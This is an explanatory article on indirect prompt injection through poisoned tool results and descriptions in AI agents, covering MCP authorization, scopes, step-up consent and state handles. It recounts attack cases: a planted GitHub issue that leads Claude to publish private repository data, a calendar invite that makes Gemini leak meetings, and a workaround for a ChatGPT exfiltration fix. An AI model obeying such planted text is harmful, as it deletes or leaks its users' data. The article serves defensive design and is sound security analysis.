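# Poisoned tool results in AI agents, and limiting authority per call instead of per connection

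## How does an AI agent use tools, and where does its permission come from?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading a file, sending an email or changing a database record, and ordinary programs carry them out. The agent reaches outside services through tools. Whatever a tool returns goes back to the model, which uses it to choose the next action, so anyone who can write into a tool's output can influence what the agent does. The damage they can cause depends on what the agent has permission to do. The user often grants that permission once, when connecting the agent to a service, and it covers every later action there. The alternative is to decide whether to allow each action just before it runs.

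*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) describes a user asking an assistant to summarize a file called report.txt. The file contains an instruction to delete it, and the model selects the action file.delete. The file remains intact unless the service runs that request. The service may well do so if it has given the assistant broad access, but it can refuse if it has given the assistant only read access.

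Reading the file, proposing the deletion and executing it are separate steps, governed by different things. Whoever wrote the file controls what the model reads. The model's training strongly influences whether it proposes the deletion. Whether the service carries out the deletion depends on the assistant's permission.

Hagverdiyev formalizes the distinction by defining a request as q = (a, r, x), where a is the action, r the resource and x the arguments. Compromise, C, equals 1 if q falls outside what the user's task authorizes, and 0 otherwise. Harmful execution, H, equals 1 only if C equals 1 and the service also ran the request. A permission rule can therefore keep H at 0 even when C is 1. Both assistants were misled equally, but the user of the one with read access still has the file.

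### The agent loop

A language model only produces output; other software has to act on it. In Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. With report.txt, the loop goes like this:

1. The application sends the model the user's request, together with a list of available tools.
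2. The model replies with a tool call, here file.read with the argument report.txt.
3. The application runs the tool and collects the tool result, which is whatever the tool returns. Here that is the text of the file.
4. The application sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the model's call and the result.
5. The model either proposes another call, which takes the loop back to step 3, or writes its final answer.

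OpenAI's *Function calling* lays out nearly the same sequence for OpenAI's models, and advises developers to expect several calls in one reply. When the application runs a tool itself, it can stop and examine the call between steps 2 and 3. It can't do this with some other tools. When a model uses Anthropic's own web search, for example, Anthropic's servers normally run the loop internally, and the model may have searched several times and read all the results before the application receives anything.

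The trouble starts at step 4. The model's context, meaning all the input it receives at a given moment, is a single sequence. Once the model has read report.txt, that sequence contains the tool definitions, the user's request for a summary, the model's own call, and a stranger's request for a deletion. Each new request to the model repeats the earlier messages, so the stranger's text stays in the context for the rest of the conversation unless the application removes it.

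The sequence does carry labels. OpenAI's interface marks a tool result as the output of a function call and links it to that call with an identifier. Anthropic's interface puts the result in a specially marked block within a message that has the user's role. Developers can also train models to give less weight to anything labelled "data". In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre regards all such measures as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none built in. In a March 2026 blog post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used tool standard, accepted that language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's in a web page, an email or a calendar event (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Labels may well make a model less likely to follow the wrong instruction, but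 neither body treats them as a guarantee.

### Connectors, tokens and scopes

A connector is the software link between an agent and an outside service, such as the user's cloud drive, and includes the credential for that service. Many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and handed to a fund under the Linux Foundation a year later.

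Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the person uses, such as a chat assistant on a laptop. It holds the conversation and coordinates the model. A server is a program that offers tools, such as tools to list, read and delete the files in a folder. It may run on the same laptop or somewhere on the internet. A client is a component inside the host that communicates with exactly one server. Someone who connects a drive and a calendar to the assistant has one host, two clients and two servers.

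In this design, only the host has the full conversation, and one server is not supposed to see into another. But the host gathers what the servers return into the context of a single model, so a sentence in a calendar entry can lead the model to propose a call to the drive, even though the two servers exchange no data directly. The protocol's maintainers therefore treat risk as a property of the whole session, with its particular mix of tools, rather than of any one server.

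Before a server hands over private files, it needs evidence that their owner has agreed. This is usually an access token, a string of characters that the client attaches to its requests. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional and defines its purpose as letting clients make requests on behalf of the people who own the data. According to WorkOS, a company that sells login software, a separate authorization server obtains the user's consent and then issues a short-lived token that is valid for only one MCP server.

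A scope is a named permission attached to the token. Suppose the user connects the drive and presses "Allow" on a consent page, and the client receives a token with the scopes files:read and files:write. The assistant can now read and write files, and it can also delete them if the drive treats deletion as a kind of writing. Neither scope is limited to report.txt or to the task of summarizing.

### Poisoned results and poisoned descriptions

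Text from an MCP server reaches the model by more than one route, and the route determines who can attack. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client sends a tools/list request, and the server returns each tool's name, expected arguments and a description in ordinary language. To use a tool, the client sends a tools/call request, and the server returns a result. In the specification's example, a tool named get_weather has a one-line description saying that it gets the weather for a location, and its result for New York is 72°F and partly cloudy.

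Tool-result poisoning means placing instructions or false data in a tool result to change the agent's later actions. One example is adding a line to the New York weather report telling the assistant to forward the user's mail. Another is adding a false storm warning to make the agent cancel a trip. This can happen even when the server works as intended, because a calendar server returns whatever the sender of an invitation typed, and a file server returns whatever is in the file.

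Tool-description poisoning means placing instructions in the text that tells the model what a tool does. The security company Invariant Labs drew attention to it in *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025), under the name "Tool Poisoning Attacks". The name is a little ambiguous, since it could equally cover poisoned results. The programmer Simon Willison took up the term and noted that the model sees these descriptions while the user normally does not. To poison a description, an attacker must run the server or be able to alter what it publishes. The planted text then has a good position in the context. OpenAI's interface, for instance, inserts tool definitions into the system message, where developers also put their own instructions, so the planted text is present before the agent has called any tool.

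A company that vets servers before installing them gains some protection against poisoned tool descriptions, although MCP allows a server's list of tools to change later. Vetting does much less against poisoned results, because the attacker never needs to touch the server and may only need to send the user an email.

Security researchers group both attacks under indirect prompt injection, in which instructions reach a model through content it processes rather than from its user. The term also covers attacks that involve no tool, such as hidden instructions in a document that the user attaches to a chat. It fits false data less well. An invoice with the wrong bank account number contains no instructions, so a filter that searches for them will find nothing, but an agent that pays the invoice still does what the attacker wanted.

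### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he called a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on how people used the programming language in a file named STAT, in the system directory SYSX. The operators gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory so that it could write to STAT.

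The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named BILL. One user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources. It used the user's authority to write the user's output and its own to write the statistics, but it could not specify which to use when it opened a file. The compiler was a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to use it for them.

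Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found problems with each. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output in SYSX, but some users might have a legitimate reason to want it there. It could refuse the name BILL, but BILL was not the only sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability both identifies an object and authorizes its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user with no right to write to BILL would not have a capability for it.

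An agent with a connector is in much the same position as the compiler. It works for the user, it holds a token that can do far more than the task requires, and text can induce it to use that token on someone else's behalf. Checking the caller's identity does not help. In the report.txt case, the caller is the user's own assistant with a valid token, just as the caller at Tymshare was a properly licensed compiler.

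The agent's position is worse than the compiler's in two respects. The user who destroyed the billing file had an account and ran the compiler himself, whereas someone who plants a sentence in report.txt need not have any dealings with the assistant. The compiler's programmers also knew which line of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so in principle they could attach the right authority to each, but a model's proposal to delete a file comes with no dependable record of whose sentence prompted it. The NCSC therefore suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", which shifts attention from curing the confusion to limiting what the deputy can do.

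### Per-connection and per-call authority

Per-connection authority is the permission set by the credential the user grants at connection, and every later call can use that permission. For example, a token with files:read and files:write permits file.read on report.txt, which the task needs. If the drive treats deletion as writing, the token also permits file.delete on report.txt and every other file the user has.

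Authority in MCP is still effectively granted per connection, even though the revision of 28 July 2026 removed sessions from the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now stands alone and carries its own credentials, so a server can check the token on every call. But the client ordinarily sends the same token, with the scopes the user accepted at the outset, until it expires. Each check gives the same result because nothing in the token depends on what the user has asked for today.

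If the user had granted only files:read, report.txt would have been safe, but the assistant could still have read every other file on the drive. It also would have been unable to clear out old drafts when the user asked for help with that an hour later. A scope fixed in advance tends to be broad because it has to cover whatever the user may want over the life of the connection.

Per-call authority is permission decided for one proposed call, including its arguments, just before it runs. The authorization gate, a component outside the model, compares the call with what the current task allows. While the assistant is summarizing report.txt, the gate allows file.read on that file and denies file.delete, even if the token permits deletion. When the user later asks to delete old drafts, the gate can allow file.delete on the drafts and still deny it on report.txt.

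Some designs lie between the two. Hagverdiyev tests credentials that list the actions and resources permitted for one task, and the service checks each request against that list before running it. This permission is far narrower than files:write, but it covers the whole task, and the service checks only the action and resource, not the other arguments. In these tests, a person wrote and reviewed the list beforehand. That is easy enough for "summarize report.txt" but harder for "deal with the invoices in my inbox", because the user has not yet read the messages that determine which calls the task will need.

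## How does a poisoned tool result change an agent's next action?

Anyone who can email the user can put text in front of the model just as it decides what to do about the invoices in the inbox. This is usually easy, but it has become much harder to get the best models of 2026 to act on that text. Cheaper models often still do.

### Who can write into a tool result?

Google's Chrome team addressed this question in June 2026 in security guidance for WebMCP, a draft standard that lets a website offer tools to an AI agent in the visitor's browser. The agent can use the visitor's logged-in session, so a shop's checkout tool could place orders on the visitor's account. The guidance warns of "malicious manifests" and "contaminated outputs" (Chrome for Developers, 2026). Malicious manifests are a form of tool-description poisoning in which the instructions may also be in a tool's name or parameters.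 Contaminated outputs are poisoned results from otherwise trustworthy sites, with the instructions inside third-party data such as a user comment.

*Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025) notes that harmful output may come from the website itself as well as from untrusted content. A poisoned result could therefore come from the tool's operator or from anyone whose text the tool returns.

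A hostile operator must first get someone to connect the tool. Ox Security looked for suspicious components in four software ecosystems between July and October 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that 22% of the MCP servers Ox flagged contained prompt injection or tool poisoning. That figure covers only servers already under suspicion and comes from a company that sells protection against them, so it is weak evidence about the average server. Ox also found that 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure the publisher controlled, where nobody else can verify the deployed code. Such a server could return clean results during a company's review and poisoned ones afterwards.

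An outsider needs much less, often only the user's email address. A support tool returns whatever customers type into tickets, and a shopping tool returns reviews. Even a company's own database may include a "comments" field that anyone can fill in through a web form. For this reason, *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), a paper from the Chinese Academy of Sciences that proposes a check on agents' tool calls, treats every tool result as untrusted. It assumes that an attacker may control structured fields as well as free text.

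Tool builders can at least warn the agent by labeling tools that return user-generated or external content. Chrome for Developers (2026) asks them to do this with untrustedContentHint in its companion guidance for websites. An honest shop can add the label to its review tool, but a hostile site will leave it off, and an email or calendar tool would need it almost all the time. The label also doesn't specify how the agent should handle the text, such as reviews that the user presumably wanted it to read.

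### From a public issue to private data

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, May 2025) shows the whole path from a poisoned tool result to an agent's next action. In this demonstration, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner attacked a demo account on GitHub, a site where programmers keep code in folders called repositories. The account had a public repository containing a simple Pacman game and several private ones containing personal projects. Its owner used the Claude Desktop application with the model Claude 4 Opus, connected to the account through GitHub's official MCP server.

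Anyone may file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers filed one on the Pacman game. As quoted by Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, it praised the project, regretted that the author was not better known, and proposed a remedy: read the README files (the introductory notes) of all the author's repositories and add a chapter. The attack then ran as follows:

1. The user asked Claude to look at the open issues in the public repository.
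2. Claude called a tool to fetch the issues. The server correctly returned them, including the planted one.
3. Claude made further calls that brought data from the private repositories into its context.
4. Claude called a tool to open a pull request, which is a proposed change to a repository, on the Pacman game. The proposed text contained what it had just read.

The pull request was public, so the attacker could read it. It named private repositories and disclosed the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

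This sequence required no fault in GitHub's software. The server returned real issues, and the owner was entitled to read the private repositories and propose changes to the Pacman game. The poisoned result changed the agent's next action twice, first leading it to read repositories that the user had not mentioned and then to publish what it found there. Through a single connector, Claude had all three elements of the dangerous combination that Willison (2025) describes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

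The credential determined what the attack could access. Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server works on the user's account, so the agent could access private information. Invariant recommended limiting an agent to the repositories it needs, but considered ordinary token permissions too rigid for this. As an alternative, it gave the example of a rule that compares the owner and repository named in each call with those in earlier calls, and blocks a second repository in the same session. This rule would have stopped the attack at step 3, but it would also stop a user who wants to copy a bug fix from one repository to another. Invariant was also promoting its own product for enforcing such rules.

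As a safeguard, Claude Desktop asks the user by default to confirm each tool call, and an attentive user might have wondered why a question about Pacman required reading a private project. Invariant said that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, but gave no figure. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* presents this as the researchers' suspicion.

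Invariant said GitHub could not fix the problem by patching its server, because the weakness was in how the whole agent system fitted together. Anthropic has since replaced Claude 4 Opus with models that resist injected instructions better. That makes step 3 less likely, but the credential would still give access to the private repositories if a newer model made the same calls.

In a case from January 2026, the attacker needed to send only a calendar invitation. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) relays the account of Miggo Security, which found the flaw. The attacker put instructions in the event's description and invited the target. The instructions took effect when the target asked Google's Gemini assistant an ordinary question, such as whether they had any meetings on Tuesday. Gemini read the event, summarized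 the day's private meetings, wrote the summary into a new event and gave the user a harmless answer. In many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could see the new event. Google has since fixed the flaw.

A user asked to approve the calendar event might well have agreed, because creating one does not look like sending data to a stranger. The Gemini case also shows that poisoned text can arrive long before the question that activates it. Both cases show that an attack can succeed, but a demonstration by the people who designed the attack does not show how often it would.

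### Why does the model act on the text?

A poisoned tool result can change an agent's next action partly because the model receives instructions and data in a single sequence. This would matter less if models were less likely to act on what they read. Willison points out that they follow instructions in content because following instructions is what makes them useful. For example, someone who asks an agent to install a program by following the steps on a web page wants it to take instructions from that page.

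Even tasks without any such steps depend on tool results. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent doesn't know the file's identifier until a search returns it, so the search result has to influence the next call. Suppose the same result also contains an instruction to send a copy to an attacker's address. That would influence the next call too, but by adding a recipient the user never chose. The agent can't do the task if it ignores the whole result, but accepting all of it would also send the report to the attacker.

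The paper expresses the distinction as Induced(c, O) ⇏ Permitted_U(c), where c is a proposed call, O is a tool result and U is the user's request. Even if O led the model to propose c, U may not permit c. An authorization gate can apply this distinction when it checks the call, but a language model has to make the same judgment while reading text that someone may have written to mislead it.

A skilled attacker therefore makes the unwanted action look like part of the job. The planted GitHub issue contained an ordinary request for a documentation improvement, with no instruction for Claude to steal anything.

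*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports results from a companion benchmark that requests the same dangerous action either bluntly or as something the agent must do to complete the user's task. The task framing raised the share of trials in which the agent attempted the action from 28.3% to 100% for glm-4.7, from 2.7% to 45.9% for mistral-large, and from 0% to 57.1% for gemma-3-12b-it. Each comparison used between 46 and 74 cases, and the confidence intervals for these three increases are well above zero.

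The effect isn't universal. Mellafe Zuvic also tested Latam-GPT, a Latin American model. In English its rate rose from 32% to 52%, though the interval for the paired comparison included zero. In Spanish it fell from 24% to 4%. He suggests that the model may really be more robust in Spanish, but that its compression and the text-based format for its tool calls could also have distorted the result. His paper covers only a selection of the benchmark's models, so the three large increases may not be typical, but they do show that a model can refuse a crude injection almost every time and still be easy to fool with a better one.

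### How well do current models resist?

The choice of model matters a great deal. Mellafe Zuvic reports a comparison of 27 models under the task framing. The 12 cheaper models, of the sort a company might choose for high-volume work, had a mean attempt rate of 0.603, compared with 0.189 for the 15 flagship models.

These are attempted actions, not actual breaches. The benchmark counts an attack as successful when the model issues the unauthorized call or reveals a planted marker string that proves it leaked the data. The tests ran in a sandbox that no real secret or money could leave, and in a real deployment some of those calls would have failed for lack of permission. The ratio between the two groups is only a rough guide because the comparison has no paired confidence interval. The groups also overlap. Among the cheaper models, gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air attempted the action every time.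 Among the flagships, gemini-3.1-pro-preview never did, but others had high rates. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and a company that has updated its model since then may do better.

The newest system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's capabilities and safety, give much lower figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, summarizes the model's performance as similar to or better than that of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it reports. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), simplifies this to "more resistant". The system card's summary adds that in some circumstances Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions.

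OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's flagship model withstood 99.79% of indirect injection attempts in its own tests, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. Successful attacks fell from about one in 27 attempts to about one in 480. OpenAI has also retired an older injection test, "Connectors", because recent models were scoring near the maximum on it.

The 99.79% warrants caution because a model should do well against the kind of attack it was trained to resist. OpenAI generates these attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and uses the same approach to train the model.

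Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, offers a more independent measure. Its benchmark for indirect prompt injection draws on attacks collected in its public arenas, and it estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces the results that Anthropic published with Opus 5, and OpenAI published its own set with Astra:

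| Model | Success within 15 attempts, published by Anthropic | Success within 15 attempts, published by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

The order of the two leading models in the table may well be right, but the size of the gap between them is uncertain. Opus 5 appears four times as robust as Astra, but GPT-5.6 Sol is in both columns and its two figures differ by seven percentage points, so the attacks or the settings must have differed. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from the arenas held in the first months of 2026, and it tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled.

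Gray Swan is also not wholly separate from the companies whose models it tests. Staff from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote a paper on a large public competition on indirect injection with members of the British and American government institutes for AI security (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026). The government institutes' involvement is reassuring, but the paper is not an independent audit.

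Robustness rankings also change with the attacker. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against its sister model Terra, and 2.94% against another sister model, Luna. But in the results that Schneier reproduces, Sol was the most robust of the three.

Attacks succeeded more often in a test where they were adapted to the model. On the Gray Swan benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. VentureBeat reports another test of Opus 4.8, in which Gray Swan's Shade tool adapted its attacks to the model in a coding environment. In that test, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards on. The two tests also used different tasks, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference. Still, a fixed set of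 attacks probably understates what a patient attacker can do against a particular agent.

Repetition also favors the attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%, that chance is about 3% for 15 attempts and 63% for 500. The measured rate for 15 attempts was only 2.0%, which suggests that successes are concentrated in certain scenarios and that repeating an attack in the others gains little. But an attacker who emails a poisoned invoice to 10,000 companies can succeed if any one of them is vulnerable.

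### Why do filters and training give no guarantee?

A filter examines a tool result before the agent reads it, or marks the result so that the agent treats it with suspicion. Chrome for Developers recommends several such measures and classes them as probabilistic. One measure wraps untrusted text in tags. This adds little overhead, but an attacker who guesses the closing tag can write it into a review, making the rest of the review appear to be outside the untrusted section. Another measure encodes the text in Base64, which uses only letters, digits and a few symbols, so that an attacker cannot forge the boundary. This takes about a third more tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and the model still reads the same request once it decodes the text. The guidance therefore includes a system instruction never to follow commands in the decoded text. The model will probably obey it,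 but the defense still depends on the model choosing the right instruction to follow, which is the original problem.

A classifier, a separate model trained to recognize attacks, can block a result before the agent reads it. Invariant reported that many off-the-shelf detectors missed its GitHub attack, which is not very surprising because an issue that asks for a new chapter resembles thousands of legitimate issues. A stricter classifier would catch more attacks but also block some ordinary emails in which a colleague asks for something. A classifier that is itself a language model also has to read the attacker's text, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences paper cites earlier work in which injected text manipulated such detectors. False data can also get past a classifier, as in the attacks described in The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026).

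Fixes that block one attack technique tend to lead to another. The security company Radware had shown that a single email could make a ChatGPT research agent leak data from the user's mailbox through web addresses. OpenAI responded by restricting how ChatGPT could alter web addresses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, one of the Radware researchers then found a way to leak data without breaking the restriction. He reported it in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December.

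Training has done more than filters to make the model itself resistant, and models have improved from one generation to the next. But developers train and test on a finite set of attacks, while an attacker can phrase a request in any way. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. That is an excellent result, but even if those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, zero failures in 129 would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. The sample also isn't random in practice, because attackers look for cases that the tests left out.

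In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). Chrome for Developers says safety cannot be guaranteed inside the model, because models are probabilistic. Its guidance therefore combines filters with fixed rules, such as restricting an agent to websites relevant to the user's task. Under that rule, a poisoned review may still cause the model to try to send the user's address to an attacker's site, but the software around the model blocks the connection.

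## What may an agent do once it is connected?

When the model proposes a harmful call, the outcome depends on what the connected service accepts. The MCP specification of 28 July 2026 has detailed rules about how an agent gets access to a server, but far fewer about which calls the agent may then make. It leaves most of those decisions to the people who build servers and agents.

### Where does the credential come from?

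Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the rules differ for remote and local servers. Under the specification, a server that clients reach over HTTP should use OAuth, the standard behind the consent pages where a user lets one application act on their account in another. A local server often uses STDIO instead, where the host starts the server as a program on the user's computer and exchanges text with it directly. STDIO servers should not use the OAuth procedure and should take their credentials from the environment, which in practice often means a key that the user has pasted into a settings file.

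A STDIO server may have no consent page, and whoever created its key chose the key's permissions, perhaps months earlier. A local file server may not need a key. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* tells client developers to warn users that local servers run with the same privileges as the client. Such a server can usually delete any file that the user can, unless it runs in a sandbox.

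A server on the internet may also require no credential. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, cites a scan by the security company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet in late April. That figure counts all the services the scan could reach, some of which may require a login.

If a server does use OAuth, the client must name that server when it requests a token, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other. This prevents a malicious calendar server from using the token it receives to open the user's drive. It doesn't prevent an agent from misusing a token at the server it was issued for. In Invariant Labs' GitHub attack, every call went to the service the owner had connected.

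### Which scopes does the client request?

The client normally learns from the server which scopes to request. Its first request has no token, so the server returns an HTTP 401 error, which should list the scopes needed, such as files:read. If the error lists none, the client requests every scope in the server's published list, scopes_supported. If the server has no such list either, the client requests a token without specifying scopes.

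A general-purpose client requests everything because it connects to servers that its developers have never seen and usually can't tell which permissions a particular server needs. The maintainers therefore leave the decision to the authorization server and the user, who can grant less than the client requests. The maintainers also intend scopes_supported to contain only the minimum for basic use.

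Some servers will publish a longer list, and Model Context Protocol names publishing every possible scope there as a common mistake. If a server does this and also omits scopes from its error, the client requests everything the server can offer, and a user in a hurry may well press "Allow". Some users decline a long list of permissions altogether, which is safe but leaves them without the connector.

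### How does authority grow during the work?

MCP's alternative to asking for everything at the start is step-up authorization, in which the client begins with few scopes and requests more when a call fails for lack of permission. With the report.txt example, it could go like this:

1. The user asks for a summary of report.txt. The drive's server asks for files:read, the user approves, and the client receives a token with that scope.
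2. The user asks the assistant to save the summary as a new file. The server refuses with an insufficient_scope error that names files:write. The client requests a new token with both files:read and files:write, the user approves, and the client retries the call.
3. The user asks for a summary of another file, which contains a planted instruction to delete report.txt. The model proposes the deletion. If the drive treats deletion as writing, the server allows it, because the client still has the token from step 2.

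The user approved write access to save one summary, and it was still there when a stranger's text asked for a deletion.

The growth occurs because the client next requests R ∪ C, where R is the set of scopes it has requested so far and C is the set named in the error. The error needs to name only the scopes for the current operation, and a new token with files:write alone would make the next attempt to read a file fail. But the procedure has no step for removing files:write once the summary has been saved. R may also include scopes that the client requested but didn't receive, so a permission that the user declined the first time can reappear on the next consent page.

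The server can make an agent's authority grow faster. Model Context Protocol recommends that the server's error include related scopes that are often used together, so that the user sees fewer consent pages. This is convenient for someone about to edit ten files, but it grants more authority than someone needs to save one file.

The expiry of an access token may not undo the growth either, because the authorization server can also issue a refresh token. The client can exchange it for new access tokens without sending the user through the consent page again.

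A planted instruction can also trigger a step-up. If the instruction to delete report.txt had appeared in step 1, the server would have refused the call, and the client would normally have asked the user to grant files:write. Some users would find it odd that an assistant needs write access to summarize a file, but a consent page that lists scopes would show only files:write. It would not show that the pending call was a deletion or that the instruction came from the file.

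### What did the removal of sessions change?

Before the July revision, an MCP client and server began with a handshake, after which the server could issue a session ID for the client to attach to later requests. The handshake was mandatory but the session ID was optional for the server, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that hosts MCP. The revision removes both. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) proposed removing sessions because they had no consistent meaning. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, most desktop clients kept one from launch until the user closed the application, and web clients typically opened one per page load.

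Sessions also let developers check the user once and trust the session ID afterwards. According to Alexander, the session manager in MCP's own Python toolkit routed requests by session ID without checking that the caller was the user who had opened the session. Any other logged-in user who obtained the ID could take over the session.

Without sessions, a server can check each request independently. Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* (2026) concludes that this changes basically nothing for servers whose authorization already followed the specification, because they were already validating the token on each request. Descope sells login software and has no obvious reason to understate the change. Probably few servers must change. Alexander reports a survey in which a language model classified the code of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source server repositories. In 90%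 of them, the application's code did not refer to session IDs, and only 0.5% tied login data to session IDs.

The client can still send the same broad token with every request, but the revision affects which tools the model sees. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* records that a server's tool list no longer varies by connection. Previously, a database server could hide its query tool until the model had called another tool to connect to a database. Now it must list the query tool from the start and reject any query that lacks a valid connection identifier. The list may still depend on the token, so a drive can hide file.delete from a client that has only files:read. Hiding the tool makes the model less likely to propose a deletion, but when a user wants to delete something, the model may not make the failed call that would trigger the step-up.

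### Who may use a state handle?

A shopping server still has to keep track of what is in the user's basket between calls. It now does this with a state handle, an identifier that the server returns in one tool result and the model passes back as an argument in later calls. In Alexander's example, the model calls create_basket, receives the identifier bsk_a1b2c3, and includes it when it calls add_item or checkout.

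Session IDs traveled in request headers, where people rarely saw them. Handles are in the conversation, so they will end up in chat logs, copied text and the instructions one agent gives another. An attacker who finds the basket handle bsk_a1b2c3 in a shared chat could log in to the shop under their own name and call checkout with that handle. If the server doesn't check who owns the basket, the attacker is now using someone else's.

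Under the Model Context Protocol, servers that use authorization therefore must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. They should store each basket under both the handle and the user's identity, and take the identity from the verified token. The attacker's request then fails because the token and the basket belong to different people. Alexander compares the handle to a Google document's identifier, which appears in the web address but does not by itself let a stranger read the document. A server without logins can check only the handle, so he recommends that its handles contain at least 128 random bits and expire after a limited time.

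Kale warns that an attacker can use prompt injection to plant or read a handle and then use it as a valid credential. This works on a server that doesn't check who owns the handle. Some servers will certainly skip that check, because a handle such as a basket number doesn't look like something that needs protecting. If the server does check, another account can't use a stolen handle.

However, the ownership check doesn't solve the confused-deputy problem. Suppose a poisoned product review leads the user's agent to add an expensive item to bsk_a1b2c3 and check out. Both the token and the basket belong to the user, so the check passes. Ownership can also be too simple a test for objects that people share. An attacker could share a document with the user and plant its identifier in an email. The agent might then copy private notes into the document, and the server would allow it because the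 user has permission to write there.

### What does the specification leave to implementers?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification distinguishes requirements, marked MUST, from recommendations, marked SHOULD, which developers may ignore if they have a good reason. Servers must validate tool inputs and implement "proper access controls", but the specification prescribes no method for controlling access. Clients should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show the arguments before sending them, though a client that does neither can still comply.

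The maintainers say a common mistake is to rely on a token's scopes without any further authorization logic on the server. Developers can add this logic in several places.

One is the scope check itself. The Model Context Protocol specification allows the required scopes to depend on a request's arguments and context. The server can then apply this rule:

allow the call only if N(t, x) ⊆ S

where t is the tool, x its arguments, N(t, x) the scopes needed for that particular call, and S the scopes in the token. In an ordinary connector, N depends only on the tool, so every deletion needs files:write. A more careful server could require one scope to delete a draft and another to delete a contract. It could even define a scope for deleting report.txt alone, because the specification doesn't require servers to list every scope in advance.

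This would bring MCP close to per-call authority, but two obstacles remain. The server receives a deletion request without the conversation that led to it, so it can't check whether the user wanted the deletion. S also still accumulates. Once the user has approved the scope for contracts, a later planted instruction can use it until the token expires or someone revokes it. Very narrow scopes would limit that damage, but the user would have to go through a consent page for almost every new file.

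A company can also place a gateway between its agents and its servers. The Model Context Protocol now requires each HTTP request to carry the tool's name in a header, which is meant to let gateways authorize calls without opening the request body. A gateway could then allow file.read and block file.delete for everyone in the sales department. The name doesn't reveal which file the agent wants, but a server can ask clients to copy selected arguments into headers too. The specification's example is the region where a database query will run. The server doesn't have to expose the argument a gateway needs, and it should not expose secrets this way, since every intermediary can read the headers.

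Finally, a server can pause in the middle of a call and ask the user a question. Model Context Protocol (2026) shows a server that responds to a tool call by asking "Delete 3 files?" The client collects the answer and resends the original call, along with a block of data in which the server recorded its progress. The question concerns a specific action, unlike a consent page for files:write. It helps only if the user reads it, and people who see many such questions tend to stop reading them.

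The server must also delete the same three files that the user agreed to. In the example, the returned block of data includes the list of files. Descope warns that a server that stores such information in the block needs to protect it from tampering, because otherwise anyone able to edit the block could change what the user had approved.

### Do agent frameworks check the arguments?

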